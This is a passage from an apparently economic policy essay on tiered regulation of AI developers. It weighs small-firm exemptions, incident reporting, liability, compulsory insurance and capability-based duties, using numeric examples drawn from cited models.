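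Brock and Evans's *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985) gave this argument a formal basis. In their model, regulators tax firms for the harm they cause, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. Firms differ in size because some have more of a scarce resource, such as good managers. If compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, tiered rules can make some people better off than uniform rules would, and nobody worse off. *Regulation and small business*, an article by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, also finds that tiers can raise the net benefit of regulation, but that they discourage small firms from growing past the threshold.

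The case for exempting small developers weakens if harm doesn't shrink with developer size. Suppose certification cuts a developer's yearly chance of causing a $1 billion accident from 0.4% to 0.2%. That prevents $2 million of harm a year on average, which covers the cost of the certificate even for a developer with no sales, so no developer would be small enough to deserve an exemption. If the certificate prevents only $0.8 million of harm per developer, it is worth its cost only for developers with more than $60 million in revenue, counting its value to customers, so some exemption still makes sense.

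In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) shows that the usual argument can fail even when harm grows with output. In the model, firms differ in how efficiently they produce, and the government can see a firm's output but not its efficiency. Regulation reduces the harm from each unit but doesn't eliminate it, and it costs each regulated firm a fixed amount plus an amount per unit. Firms with output at or below a chosen threshold are exempt. The most efficient firms produce well above the threshold and comply, a middle group holds its output at the threshold, and the least efficient firms produce less.

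Raising the exemption line makes some regulated firms shrink to become exempt. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units that each cause $1 of harm, and an exempt firm's units each cause $2. If the line is at 40 units and the firm shrinks to 40, its total harm falls from $100 to $80. If the line is at 60 and it shrinks to 60, its total harm rises to $120. So shrinking to avoid a rule can make society safer if the firm shrinks enough, although the policy debate usually treats it only as a drawback.

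Compliance costs affect the best exemption threshold only indirectly. A firm that is indifferent between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption saves its compliance cost by shrinking but loses an equal amount of profit on forgone sales, so the only net effect on society is the change in harm. Higher compliance costs do change which firms are close to the threshold, but this can favour a lower exemption as easily as a higher one. In some cases the best exemption is zero, however expensive compliance is, because an exemption attracts small firms whose output does more harm than good.

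Kaplow cites China's decision to close small businesses that caused a vastly disproportionate share of its water pollution, and an American study suggesting that air quality suffered when production moved to small new plants that inspectors rarely visited. An exemption for small AI developers could similarly attract risky work, such as offering a model that larger companies have refused to release.

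Kaplow assumes that harm is proportional to output, which suits everyday harms such as bad advice. Exemptions look even worse for catastrophic misuse, because a developer that halves its sales to qualify still has the same model, and an attacker needs only one copy.

Kaplow also shows that separate taxes on regulated and unregulated output can produce the best possible result if each equals the harm caused. In the certification example, the taxes would be one cent per dollar of sales for uncertified developers and half a cent for certified ones. The margins become 9% and 11.5%, and the cutoff falls to $80 million, where certification becomes worthwhile for society. The break-even scale in the lower tier rises to $11 million. This works only if the tax office knows how much harm a dollar of sales causes, and it doesn't fit a free open-weight model, which has no sales to tax.

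### Duties for the lower tier

The remaining remedies make the lower tier safer without requiring everyone in it to buy a certificate. Incident reporting is the cheapest. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws already require it of every frontier developer, and legislators could extend it to companies below the compute line. A report takes staff time only when something goes wrong, so the requirement hardly affects whether new companies enter the market. Reports also give regulators the evidence they would need to move a line between tiers. Reporting does not prevent the first accident, however, and small companies may notice fewer incidents because they monitor less. The developer of an open-weight model may never hear of incidents involving it.

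Minimum safety standards go further and cost more. In Tsoy's model, strict standards reduce profits and can drive the AI provider out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophes. If they are possible, driving out a careless provider might be better.

Liability scales with the harm, since a company that hurts nobody pays no damages, but it works badly on small companies that lack the assets to pay a judgment. Kaplow cites a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries exposed to liability. Liability alone may therefore shift dangerous work to the companies least able to pay for accidents. The medical device study fits this pattern, since large companies improved safety more than small ones.

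Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this problem. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 million in assets refuses a $1 million precaution that would halve a 2% chance of a $500 million accident. If the law requires $500 million of cover, a fair premium is $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, so spending $1 million on the precaution saves the developer $5 million in premiums.

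But it has to pay a $5 million premium. With $1 million in other fixed costs, $1 million for the precaution and a 10% margin, it needs $70 million in revenue to break even. Insurance can therefore be a much greater barrier to entry than a $2 million certificate. If the insurer can tell which developers are dangerous, that barrier is useful, because a harmless start-up pays very little. If it can't, it will charge everyone roughly the average premium, and careful developers will subsidize careless ones.

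Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm overall. Insured companies have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by making the company pay part of each loss, charging more for risky behaviour, inspecting, or refusing cover. But insurers also have a record of underpricing to win customers and of encouraging companies to complete checklists instead of reducing risk.

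Trout concludes that insurance works best for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers, because the market does least to discourage those. For AI, Trout favours a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single specialised insurer they own together. Trout would also ban insurers owned entirely by the one developer they insure, since those transfer no risk.

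Joint ownership gives each developer a reason to watch the others, because each helps pay for the others' accidents. A single insurer also has no competitors to undercut. But the developers would run the body that judges them, and the proposal covers only the leading developers, so it wouldn't reach a small company with a dangerous model. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although the company didn't fund the research.

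Legislators could reach that company by basing duties on what a model can do instead of how much its developer earns. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon would have the full duties whatever its size, and a much larger company with a harmless model would have almost none. But someone has to test every model to find out which duties apply, and that test is itself a fixed cost for every developer. A small developer could afford a test at $10,000 per model, the price cap in O'Keefe and Frazier's example, but often not one at $500,000. An automated trigger would therefore be particularly useful for cheap screening, with a full audit only for the models that fail.

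A small developer whose model fails the screen may be unable to pay for the audit. The $20 million developer in the certification example would lose $0.6 million a year if it paid the full cost and earn $0.9 million with a 75% subsidy. If certification cut its model's harm from $1.6 million a year to $0.8 million, the government would be spending $1.5 million a year to keep the developer open, while letting it close would prevent all of the harm at no cost to taxpayers. The subsidy makes sense only if customers would lose a lot from the closure, for example because the developer keeps larger companies' prices down.
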